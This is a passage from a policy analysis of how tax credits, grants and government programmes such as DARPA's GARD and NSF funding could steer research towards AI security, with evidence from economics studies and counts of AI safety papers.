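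Ordinary company cybersecurity should mostly not qualify. The list of research areas from Americans for Responsible Innovation includes protections against "unauthorized access", which could be read broadly to cover passwords, guards and network monitoring. If Matrix spent $100 million on these and claimed it along with its $40 million of research, its 25% credit would rise from $10 million to $35 million without any new research. The credit should cover developing hardware that keeps a model's weights encrypted while the model is running, but not buying and installing that hardware, even though the country may benefit greatly from its use. A purchase subsidy or a legal requirement would more directly get companies to protect their weights.

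The same distinction between developing a method and using it would settle many other cases. Its main drawback is that the credit wouldn't reward careful, repetitive use of known methods, which may sometimes prevent more harm than inventing new ones.

### Could the government catch relabelling?

Audits deter relabelling only if a company expects to lose money by relabelling. If Matrix relabels $10 million of spending, it gains $2.5 million. Suppose it must repay that gain plus a 20% penalty if caught, a total of $3 million. Relabelling is then profitable on average unless the chance of detection is above 83%. Doubling the repayment to $6 million would lower that threshold to 42%, but would also frighten honest companies whose projects are near the boundary of what qualifies.

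Very few companies train the most advanced models, so the IRS could examine all their claims for an AI security credit every year. Chen and colleagues found that where relabelling is common, a programme with a threshold can produce real research more cheaply than a credit for everyone, because officials can concentrate on fewer companies. A narrow AI credit could let officials do the same without a threshold.

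Even if the IRS examined every claim, it would miss some false ones. Eyal and Arbel suggest that the agency could use its experience with research claims, require detailed records and rely on industry benchmarks. The records would help most if companies had to describe each project's purpose before starting it. Benchmarks are riskier because scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a company might earn a safety credit by training a bigger model.

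The IRS could also compare changes in different parts of a company's research budget. If Matrix's reported security research doubled in the credit's first year and its capability research fell by the same amount, the company would have either moved people to security research or relabeled capability research as security research. Staff records and computer logs could help the IRS tell which had happened.

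Certifying projects in advance would give companies more certainty. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug is for a rare disease before the company can claim the credit, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do something similar for security projects. The center would need more staff, and companies would have to wait for a decision, so the credit would lose some of its advantage over a grant. Certification can also keep eligible companies away. Chen and colleagues estimate that 50% to 64% of the large companies that could have responded to InnoCom did not, at least partly because of its other requirements.

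Mandatory publication would make it difficult for a company to claim the credit for spending that produced no research findings, such as a travel budget. But a company could still publish one insubstantial paper and claim that it cost $20 million. To prevent this, the government could require companies to report each project's cost alongside the resulting paper, and to let officials read any passages removed for security reasons.

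Publication is much less useful for judging additionality. An excellent paper may describe work that the company had already planned and would have published without the credit.

### The baseline problem

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes to solve this by requiring companies to spend more than they did the year before. Haykel says the rule ensures that the credit rewards new investment, but that depends on what the 25% applies to.

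Suppose it applies only to the increase over last year. If Matrix spends an extra dollar now, it earns a credit of *c*. But that dollar also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, so next year's credit falls by *c*. If the company discounts future money at a rate *r*, the extra dollar is worth

*c* − *c*/(1 + *r*) = *c* × *r*/(1 + *r*).

With a 25% credit and a 10% discount rate, the company gains 0.25 × 0.1/1.1, or 2.3 cents per dollar, because it gets little more than a year's use of the 25 cents. The shared defence needed a subsidy of more than 20 cents per dollar, so it would still be unprofitable with this credit.

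The calculation assumes that Matrix exceeds its baseline in both years. If it expects to fall short next year, an extra dollar today earns the full 25 cents, which gives the company a reason to bunch its spending. Matrix would receive nothing for spending $50 million every year, but if it alternated between $40 million and $60 million, it would earn $5 million every other year for the same total spending.

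In Haykel's example, the credit instead applies to all qualifying spending once a company spends more than it did the year before. If Matrix spent $40 million last year and spends $40 million again, it gets nothing. If it spends one dollar more, it gets $10 million. By adding a dollar every year, it could collect $100 million over the credit's ten-year life while increasing its annual research spending by a total of $10.

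This resembles the Chinese threshold and would encourage the same behaviour. A company slightly short could make up the difference by relabelling a small project. A company that had planned to spend $35 million could spend another $5 million on almost anything that qualified and receive $10 million. Some of that extra research might be good, but the company would profit even if it were worthless.

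The table compares four possible baselines for a 25% credit. It assumes that Matrix spent $40 million in each of the past three years, spends $60 million this year and continues to exceed its baseline.

| What the credit covers | Credit this year | Value of one extra dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
| The increase over last year | $5 million | 2.3 cents |
| All spending, once it exceeds last year's | $15 million | 25 cents |
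| Spending above half the average of the past three years | $10 million | 14.6 cents |
| The increase over a fixed $40 million | $5 million | 25 cents |

The existing American credit uses the third design. At the credit's 14% rate, the same arithmetic gives 8.2 cents, in line with the Congressional Research Service's estimate of about 8%.

A credit on the increase over last year costs the government little. *Impacts of R&D Tax Incentives*, a set of slides reviewing the evidence, cites a 2007 study by Parsons and Phillips in which incremental credits produced more research per dollar of lost revenue than credits on all spending. Still, an incentive of 2.3 cents is unlikely to change many decisions at a large AI company.

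The fixed baseline looks best in the table because it gives the full incentive without paying for old research, but it goes out of date. America's older "regular" credit bases its baseline for established companies on their research and sales from 1984 to 1988. The law also sets the baseline at no less than half of current research spending, and enough companies have reached that limit that the 20% credit usually works like a 10% credit on all their research spending. AI companies grow much faster than most, so a fixed baseline would go out of date sooner for them, and a new company would have no past spending to base one on.

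Congress could instead tie the baseline to each company's total research. Suppose security research was 5% of Matrix's total before the law, or $40 million out of $800 million. If the total doubled to $1.6 billion, the baseline would rise to $80 million, and Matrix would earn the credit only on security spending above that. A company that moved a team from capability to security would get the full 25 cents per dollar, because its total, and therefore its baseline, would not change.

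The stronger incentive would also reward relabelling. If the baseline were the previous year's spending, a company that relabelled a permanent $10 million-a-year activity as security research would gain $2.5 million once, but with a fixed baseline or a fixed share it would gain that amount every year. Companies would also have a reason to report as little security research as possible before the law took effect, so Congress would need to base the calculation on years that had ended before anyone proposed the credit.

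## Do grants create new research and change what researchers study?

Grants avoid the baseline problem because the government pays for a particular proposal instead of rewarding a company for beating last year's spending. They seem to create new research, most clearly in small firms that are short of money. They can also change what researchers study, but this is expensive, and researchers who move far from their own field tend to do less influential work.

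A grant can change what researchers study without increasing the total amount of research. Suppose a team that secures hospital software wins the $500,000 grant to study attacks on AI agents, drops its old project, and nobody else takes it up. There is then one more study of AI security but no more research overall. If the team instead hires two people who would otherwise have left research, the total grows too. A government might be satisfied with the first outcome if it thinks attacks on agents matter more than attacks on hospitals.

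### Small firms

The best evidence on total research comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies fund research in small firms. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the Department of Energy's rankings of applicants to compare firms just above the cutoff for an award with firms just below it. The sample covers more than 5,000 applicants from 1983 to 2013, according to Research Money's *Using research findings to design a better SBIR for Canada*. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital and raised its patents and revenue. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), puts the chance of getting venture capital at 10% without an award and 19% with one.

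Grant winners attracted more private money, which suggests that the grants didn't merely replace it. Howell finds that the results probably don't come from investors treating the award as a seal of approval, which could have let firms raise money without doing better research. The effects were stronger in firms that were short of cash, as with British tax relief.

The larger follow-up grants achieved far less. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that they had no measurable effect except a small rise in patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for a second grant, and Howell found signs that those that did tended to be the weaker firms (adverse selection). A government with $10 million for AI security start-ups might therefore do better with many small first grants than a few large follow-up grants.

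*The causal effects of R&D grants*, a set of slides on this research, contrasts Howell's finding with a study of a regional scheme in Italy that found no effect, although both studies compared applicants just above and below a cut-off. The energy firms in Howell's study also had something to sell. So does a start-up that tests AI agents for banks, but a group that studies whether a future model might deceive its developers has no product and won't attract venture capital, however good its work is. An agency that judged its grants by the private investment that followed would gradually stop funding such groups.

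### University and defence research

Universities do much of the AI security research that governments fund, and companies may build on the published results. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, measured this effect for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH review panels rank proposals on several diseases together, so a proposal's chances depend partly on which others the panel receives. Azoulay and colleagues used quirks like this to find research areas that got extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise, then linked the grants to companies' patents. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private patents.

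Whether 2.3 patents is a good return depends on their value, which Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure. One successful drug could repay the money many times over. Patents are a poorer measure for AI security, because a defence that a team published for everyone to copy would not be counted.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether public research money leads companies to spend more of their own on research. A simple comparison could mislead, since governments may favour industries that are already growing. The researchers therefore used predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on military priorities than on an industry's commercial prospects. Their data covered industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual French firms. In the 2019 version, they found that a 10% increase in government-funded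 research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. Companies in the same industry abroad also did more research, and productivity rose.

It would be a mistake to apply those percentages to AI, where companies already outspend the non-defence agencies by about twenty to one. A 10% increase in those agencies' AI spending would be about $330 million, while 5% of the $62.4 billion that companies spent in 2023 is $3.1 billion, so each public dollar would have to attract more than nine private ones. The study is good evidence that public money can attract private money, but not of how much it would attract in AI.

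### The price of changing direction

NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The economist Kyle Myers, who describes these calls in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), used them to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist from one subject to another. According to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation*, he took data from 2002 to 2009 and measured how far the abstracts of each scientist's earlier papers used the same terms as the call. Scientists were much more likely to apply when the call resembled their past work. Myers compared how strongly they responded to money and to similarity, then estimated how much money would make up for a given difference between the call and their past work.

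Myers's 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that shifting a scientist's subject by one standard deviation took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers considered even that a small change. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), also finds large switching costs, but adds that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than offset the extra expense.

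The method assumes that scientists who use the same words study the same things, but a scientist can describe old work in new words, which is the academic equivalent of relabelling. The people who respond to a call mostly work on closely related subjects already, so they are likely to do the work well but also more likely to have been planning it before the call.

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the further scientists moved from their own earlier work, the harder their new papers were to publish, the fewer citations those papers received, and the less likely they were to be among the most-cited 5%. Patents showed a similar pattern. The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025).

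The same thing happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists from many fields began to study the virus. Papers about COVID-19 attracted unusual attention, but those by scientists from distant fields attracted much less. Hill and colleagues found the penalty across fields, career stages and funding sources, so a grant doesn't seem to remove it.

The study did not randomly assign these researchers to new subjects, and some may have moved because their old work was going badly. An outside referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), criticized the study for paying too little attention to the benefits of moving and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result.

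A less influential paper can still be worth more to society. Suppose a researcher's next paper would be worth 10 points if it were about making agents faster. A paper on protecting agents would be worth 20 from someone who knew the subject, because few people work on it. If inexperience cuts that value by 30%, the security paper is still worth 14 points, and switching is a loss only if the cut exceeds 50%. The cut probably shrinks as the researcher learns the new field, which is an argument for making grants meant to attract newcomers longer than AI Forge's 12 months.

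### How narrowly should a government define the topic?

A government that funds research on a problem may also specify the solution. The US Air Force used to do this in its part of the small-business programme, where one call asked for a coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also started an open competition, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

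The two kinds of competition ran side by side with the same review process, so they are unusually easy to compare. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–2019 and had never won an award from the programme. It compared firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it within each kind of competition.

| | Open competition | Conventional competition |
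|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anything the Air Force might need | A specified technology |
| First award | About $50,000 for three months | About $150,000 for nine months |
| Chance of a later military contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No gain |
| Chance of later venture capital | Up 12 points | No gain |
| Chance of a later patent | Up 8.9 points | No gain |
| Chance of winning more awards from the programme | No effect | Higher |

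At $50,000 an award, each additional firm that attracted venture capital cost about $417,000 ($50,000 ÷ 0.12). The conventional awards were three times as large and mainly made winners more likely to get further awards. Officials regard that as a failure because they want firms to move on to customers instead of depending on the programme.

The open competition attracted younger firms, many of them in places like Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues found that it also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions, so better applicants don't seem to fully explain its success. Conventional calls also led to more patents when they were less specific. Openness probably helped because the Air Force didn't know what firms had to offer, and because a firm that won could show investors that a very large customer was interested.

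For a firm adapting a product it is already developing for civilian buyers, though, the award may help more by introducing the firm to officials than by funding research. The study links outcomes to the firm, and a later contract may be for a different technology. The rocket company Aevum won a $50,000 award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract from the Air Force two months later. The award may have helped it meet the right officials, but it can't have paid for much of the rocket. The estimates are most reliable for firms near the cut-off, though Howell and colleagues got similar results for the whole sample.

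A completely open call would be a poor way to get AI security research, since most companies would propose something that makes AI more useful. It would be better to specify the problem and leave the method open, as most of AI Forge's challenges do. For example, asking for ways to protect a group of agents when an attacker controls some of them leaves a team free to try cryptography, monitoring or a different way of training. Asking for a filter that removes hidden text from web pages would largely decide the method in advance.

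### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

The closest precedent for a sudden public push into security research is US biodefence spending after letters containing anthrax spores were posted in October 2001. The letters contaminated scores of buildings, and at least 30,000 people needed antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The federal government spent about $60 billion on biodefence over the next decade. Much of the research money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH. Its biodefence research budget grew from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004.

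Researchers moved into topics that received funding. *Mapping Bioterrorism Agents Research Literature* (2022) found that their interest shifted towards anthrax spores and biological weapons after 2001. A study by Casman's group also found more papers and more new authors in anthrax and Ebola research after 2002.

Research output was much smaller than the budget would suggest. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman told The Scientist that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers for every $1 million of funding before 2002, and only three afterwards. If anthrax funding had grown eightfold, like NIAID's biodefence budget, the number of papers would have risen by only about 40% (8 × 3/17 = 1.41).

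The study pointed to two new security laws, which required scientists to document in detail how they moved, guarded and used dangerous germs. The laws may not be the whole explanation, because a field that grows this quickly has to build laboratories and train people, and money spent on developing a vaccine produces fewer papers than money spent on basic biology. But they are a useful warning for AI. If a government paid for research on dangerous capabilities and then required every team to work in a secure facility, part of the grant would go on guards and paperwork. Some of those precautions might be necessary, but the funder should expect less research for its money.

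In early 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of NIH, complaining that biodefence was taking money and people away from basic research. By their count, NIAID had awarded 33 grants in 1996–2000 that mentioned the most feared germs, and 497 since 2001. Grants for work on ordinary laboratory microbes had fallen by 41%. Then 77 of NIH's own scientists joined the protest, and the director agreed to meet the organisers, as Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

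According to Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, NIAID disputed the count, saying that grants for research on bacteria and yeast had risen. In its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), NIAID also disputed the reasoning. It replied that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in fiscal 2003 without the biodefence money, which Congress had added because of the anthrax attacks. On NIAID's account, ordinary microbiology had therefore lost no funding.

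Both sides could have been partly right. Even if all the money was new, the microbiologists had already been working on other subjects. When an experienced laboratory head moved to anthrax, the old subject lost that person's time until someone else took over, and training a replacement takes years. The extra money could therefore increase research over a decade while taking people from other subjects in the first few years. NIH's budget figures can't show how much of that happened. Looking at what the new anthrax researchers had studied before would be much more useful.

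The change lasted. NIAID was still spending heavily on biodefence ten years later, and Scientific American reports that the government's response to the attacks of 2001 had a profound effect on fields from infectious disease to computer security. Some benefits were hard to foresee, such as the expertise forensic scientists developed after 11 September, which later helped to identify victims of mass atrocities in Bosnia and Iraq. Yet after a decade and $60 billion, the Combating Terrorism Center still treated it as an open question whether the United States was any safer from a biological attack, which is much harder to measure than the number of papers or new researchers.

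### Would AI researchers switch more easily?

AI researchers would probably move to a neighbouring subject for much less than an extra $1 million a year, although nobody has estimated the right figure. That sum is twice the entire budget of the two-year study of attacks on agents. A microbiologist who wants to study anthrax needs a secure laboratory, permits and months of training, but a computer scientist who has been teaching agents to write programs can start attacking them within weeks, using the same tools and a model whose weights are public. Moving to protected hardware or the mathematics of alignment would take much longer.

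The bigger problem may be persuading people to work in a university at all. Biodefence grants competed mainly with other biology grants, while AI security grants compete with salaries at some of the world's richest companies. Many of the people a government wants to attract can earn several times as much by making models more capable.

When specialists are scarce, a sudden increase in funding can go mostly to higher pay. Suppose a country has 100 AI security researchers who cost $250,000 each, or $25 million a year. The government adds $10 million a year, but universities and companies can find only ten more qualified people in the first year. If they spend the whole budget on salaries, spending rises by 40% but the number of researchers rises by only 10%, and the average cost per researcher rises to about $318,000. In later years, the higher pay should attract more students, so the same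 $10 million a year would buy more research if the government kept paying it. Spending part of the money on doctoral places would also help, because it would increase the supply of researchers.

### What a grant buys when AI does part of the research

The evidence above is about research by people, but AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, which changes what a team needs from a grant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its own researchers use agents. In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

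The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI help a day at list prices, or $528,000 over 220 working days, which is more than the whole budget of the university team's two-year study. If the team's two researchers each used a tenth as much, they would together spend about $211,000 over the two years, or 42% of the grant. OpenAI's own cost is presumably well below the list price, but a university may have to pay the list price unless it gets free credits.

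A grant that covers two salaries and a little rented computing could leave a team much less productive than a similar team in a company. When OpenAI surveyed 101 of its people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the most advanced agents. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that some academic teams would be better off with one researcher and a large computing budget than with two researchers and a small one.

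Usage also changes faster than grant budgets. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates that the value of the agents' work, at list prices, was recently growing at that rate. That growth can't continue for long, but a team that fixed its computing budget at the start of a two-year grant would almost certainly budget the wrong amount. Funders could let teams move money between salaries and computing without permission, or hold back part of the computing budget until the second year.

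More computing doesn't produce proportionally more research, though. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares research to picking the apples that an agent can reach. On a problem with a clear score to improve, agents in March 2026 could make roughly as much progress as a professional makes in a month. They then got stuck until someone supplied a stronger model or better software to run it. One agent might match one person, but adding a second agent didn't help as much as adding a second person would. Agents have improved since March, so the limit is probably higher now, but there is no sign that it has disappeared.

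The evidence on overall speed is also incomplete. According to The Rundown AI, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. But nobody ran a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

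In security research, an AI agent can try thousands of hidden instructions against another agent and count how many succeed, because each attempt has a clear result. It would help much less in deciding what would count as proof that a model isn't hiding its aims. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement, and people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents make the measurable work cheap, companies will do more of it without a subsidy. Public money would then add most by paying people to work on questions that agents can't yet handle.

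Access to models may matter as much as money. AI companies can use their newest models in research before anyone outside has them, while a well-funded university team could spend two years attacking agents that the companies have already replaced. A larger grant can't buy early access, but government programmes could negotiate it for their researchers, as AISI does for its own staff.

Agents might also make it easier for researchers to change subject, because they can explain an unfamiliar literature and write code that a newcomer couldn't. The switching costs that Myers estimated and the penalty that Hill and colleagues found come mostly from years before researchers had such help, so both estimates could be too high for AI research now. But newcomers also struggle to tell which problems are worth working on, and OpenAI's researchers found that their agents lacked this kind of judgement.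 A newcomer would probably still learn it faster from an experienced colleague, so a grant meant to bring people into AI security should pay for some of that colleague's time as well as for computing.

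## Has public money moved AI research towards security?

Public money probably has moved some AI research towards security, but nobody has shown how much. A convincing study would compare the work of researchers who received grants with that of very similar researchers who didn't. Howell's studies of small firms made this kind of comparison by following applicants who narrowly won or lost. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI security.

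The existing evidence does not establish whether public money has moved AI research towards security. Counts of published papers show that more researchers are writing about safety and security, but not why. A funder's records show which subjects it paid for, but not what its researchers would have studied without the money. The history of a single programme is a little more useful because it can show what work already existed when funding began. Grant applications come closest to providing an answer, since someone could track what rejected applicants went on to study and compare it with the work of those who were funded.

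### What the National Science Foundation paid for

NSF doesn't publish how much of its AI funding goes to security, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated it for fiscal 2018 to 2022. The analysts searched for AI terms among the grants of NSF's computing directorate, its main funder of AI research, and got about 1,000 results a year. They read the titles and abstracts of 100 randomly chosen grants from each year, discarded those that weren't really about AI, and sorted the rest by main purpose. Most of the money went to making AI more capable or applying it to other subjects, and the rest went to four kinds of "trustworthy AI".

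| Main purpose | Share of the directorate's AI money | Trend, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | None visible |
| Interpretability | About 2% | No substantial growth |
| Fairness | About 2% | None visible |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 | Up, for unknown reasons |
| All four | Usually 10% to 15% | None visible |

Counting projects for which trustworthiness was only a secondary aim raises the total to about 18%.

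The government's national AI research plans of 2016 and 2019 made trustworthiness a major goal, so the flat total suggests that official strategy had little effect on what NSF funded. The 2023 plan and NSF's budget request for fiscal 2024 put more emphasis on trustworthiness, but both came too late to affect these grants.

The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate rise. Suppose 70 of each year's 100 grants were about AI and all were the same size. If the true share of trustworthy AI were 12%, chance alone could easily produce a sample share anywhere from 4% to 20% in a single year. Even comparing the first two years with the last two, the share would have to rise by nearly eight percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The study could therefore have missed an increase from 10% to 15%, which would mean 50% more money for the field. Even the rise in privacy research might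 amount to only four or five extra grants in the sample.

Robustness and interpretability, the two categories closest to AI security, together received about 8%. NSF as a whole was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research. If 8% of that also went to these two subjects, they received about $64 million a year, about three times the roughly $20 million in programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI. Ordinary grants may therefore matter more than the dedicated programmes.

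These figures are out of date, since the last grants in the sample predate ChatGPT. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reported that NSF spent over $800 million on AI in fiscal 2023, but nobody seems to have sorted the later grants by subject. The $10.9 million that NSF awarded that year for safe learning-enabled systems was about 1.4% of the total, though ordinary grants could have provided much more money for such work.

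A new count would now take little work. A language model could read every abstract instead of 100 a year, which would remove the sampling error, and people could check some of its decisions. Extending the count to the whole government would be harder. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in federal grants, found that spending records are often unclear and incomplete. The study searched agencies' calls for proposals instead and found AI grants that were missing from the spending records.

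### GARD, from call to software

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) is a useful case to trace because it had numerical targets, has finished, and produced publicly available tools. It dealt with attacks such as a sticker that makes an AI system mistake a tank for a school bus.

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, set out a four-year programme in three phases. Some teams would develop theory and defences, while another would build a testbed to evaluate them. No organisation could do both, so none would evaluate its own defences. DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack because most existing ones stopped only a particular attack.

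The main score was the share of lost accuracy that a defence restored. If a system's accuracy is *N* normally, *P* under attack, and *M* under attack with the new defence, the score is

(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*).

Suppose a system identifies 90% of images correctly, but only 10% under attack. DARPA's targets for the three phases were to recover 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 of the lost accuracy, so a defence would have to raise accuracy under attack to 34%, then 66%, and finally 86%.

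A second score was the accuracy restored by the new defence divided by the accuracy restored by an existing one. The final target was a score of 3 for images and 100 for sound and video. In the example, no defence can restore more than 80 percentage points, so a score of 100 requires the existing defence to restore less than one point. DARPA evidently expected existing defences for sound and video to restore almost no accuracy.

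DARPA doesn't seem to have published how the teams did against these targets. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The defences could be state of the art even if the best one restored only a third of the lost accuracy.

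Meeting GARD's targets would not have solved the problem either. GARD tested defences against published attacks, and developing new attacks was outside the teams' remit. The testbed's builders were to add attacks as other researchers published them. This helped, but a real attacker can study a particular defence and design an attack to defeat it.

The programme's total cost is also unclear. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, as the programme was ending. Intel described its joint project with Georgia Tech as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. The University of Maryland won $3.1 million from DARPA for work on deception attacks, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. That award was probably part of GARD. If each of four years had cost as much as the 2024 request, the total would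 be $40 million.

DARPA's *GARD* lists four public resources from researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google.

- Armory is a testbed for running defences against known attacks under repeatable conditions.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks, defences and ways to evaluate them.
- APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool systems that detect objects in real scenes.
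- Google's self-study repository contains simple examples of common approaches to defence.

GARD didn't create the toolbox, which DARPA says began outside the programme as a way for academics to share their work. Draper, GARD's manager, said that GARD took IBM's existing library and "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. At most, then, public money produced the improvements, and IBM might have made some of those anyway. Armory is more likely to have depended on public money, because no company had an obvious reason to build a neutral testbed for everyone's defences.

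Work on the tools continued after the programme ended. DARPA passed some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. IBM has since worked with that office on a hardened version of the toolbox for military uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. *Armory-library* is a repackaged version of the testbed that anyone can install with one command. DARPA also wanted civilian companies to use the tools, but it is unclear how many do.

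Adversarial robustness does not seem close to being solved. UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) describes a red team that was still stress-testing the safeguards on AI models, and DARPA made robustness one of the three original areas of AI Forge in 2026. Much of this newer work concerns language models and agents, but GARD concentrated on images, sound and video and made text optional. The university team studying hidden instructions in web pages could use GARD's approach to testing, but probably few of its defences.

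### What the paper counts show

The broadest counts of papers come from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which trained a model to recognise articles about AI safety. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000 and finds that annual output grew by 312%. The definition is deliberately very broad, and the model sometimes includes irrelevant articles.

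Despite that growth, safety was still only about 2% of AI research, the same share as in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022. Safety research had grown only about as fast as the rest of AI research, so on this measure the field had not moved towards safety by 2023.

Newer counts show a large shift since then. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Its definition was narrower and excluded fairness and ordinary reliability. Another LessWrong post, *A genealogy of AI safety*, searched arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, and counted each matching paper once.

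| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | All papers accepted there | Safety's share | Safety papers on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% | – |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% | 351 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% | 427 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% | 890 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% | 3,813 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% | – |

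Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, while GARD was running, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period there were 657 papers on interpretability, 298 on adversarial robustness and only nine on control. Control is one of AI Forge's original areas and a main subject of the Alignment Project. Because there were so few papers on it, an increase would be relatively easy to notice.

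The figures by country don't match public spending well. These come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* and cover 2019 to 2024.

| Country | Articles | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% |

British output grew more slowly than German output, even though Britain founded the well-funded AISI in 2023. The slower growth isn't evidence that British grants failed, because hardly any of the resulting papers could appear in these figures. AISI announced its first grants in 2024 and the Alignment Project's awards in 2026.

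The American figures also depend heavily on the method. The United States has 21% of the articles here but had 30% in the Observatory's count for 2018 to 2023. Its total also fell, from about 13,500 to 11,829, although the newer period is just as long and output was growing. Withdrawn papers cannot explain a drop this large, so the Observatory must have changed its classification or its records of authors' countries.

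### Who paid for the papers?

An author's employer is a poor guide to who paid for the research. The Observatory credits IBM with 241 safety articles, for example, but some of them could be GARD work that DARPA funded. Acknowledgements are a better guide because researchers usually name their funders there.

The conference study searched roughly 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations and funders, and found a connection to at least one of them in about 600. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder in ten. The published results by funder cover philanthropists but not NSF or DARPA, so they can't show the government's share.

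Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no connection to the listed organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. NSF, the Chinese government or the authors' own companies may have paid for many of the other 804. Adding government agencies to the search terms would take little work and would show how many of these papers had public support, though not how many needed it.

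*A genealogy of AI safety* compares funding with the number of papers published and finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, with about $159 million from Britain's AISI and $74 million from ARIA. Safety papers on arXiv had already doubled between 2022 and 2023, before much of that money could have produced results. Other early public funding may have contributed, but the new institutes can't explain the start of the rise.

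The same post finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and concludes that the subject attracted about 37 times as much attention as its funding would predict. This is probably wrong, because the post's list of grants leaves out most ordinary university funding. The Federation's estimate implies that NSF alone spent about $16 million a year on interpretability (2% of nearly $800 million), though the Federation used a broader definition, which explains some of the difference. The post also lists $10 million for GARD, which is only the 2024 budget request. Large government announcements are much easier to find than hundreds of university grants, so the comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch between funding and research.

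### Why rising counts are weak evidence

Other causes could have produced the same increase. Companies' own spending on AI research in the United States tripled between 2020 and 2023, philanthropists gave more, and public concern about AI grew. ChatGPT and its rivals also gave university researchers new systems to study, and a student with a laptop and a little API credit could attack a leading model without a grant.

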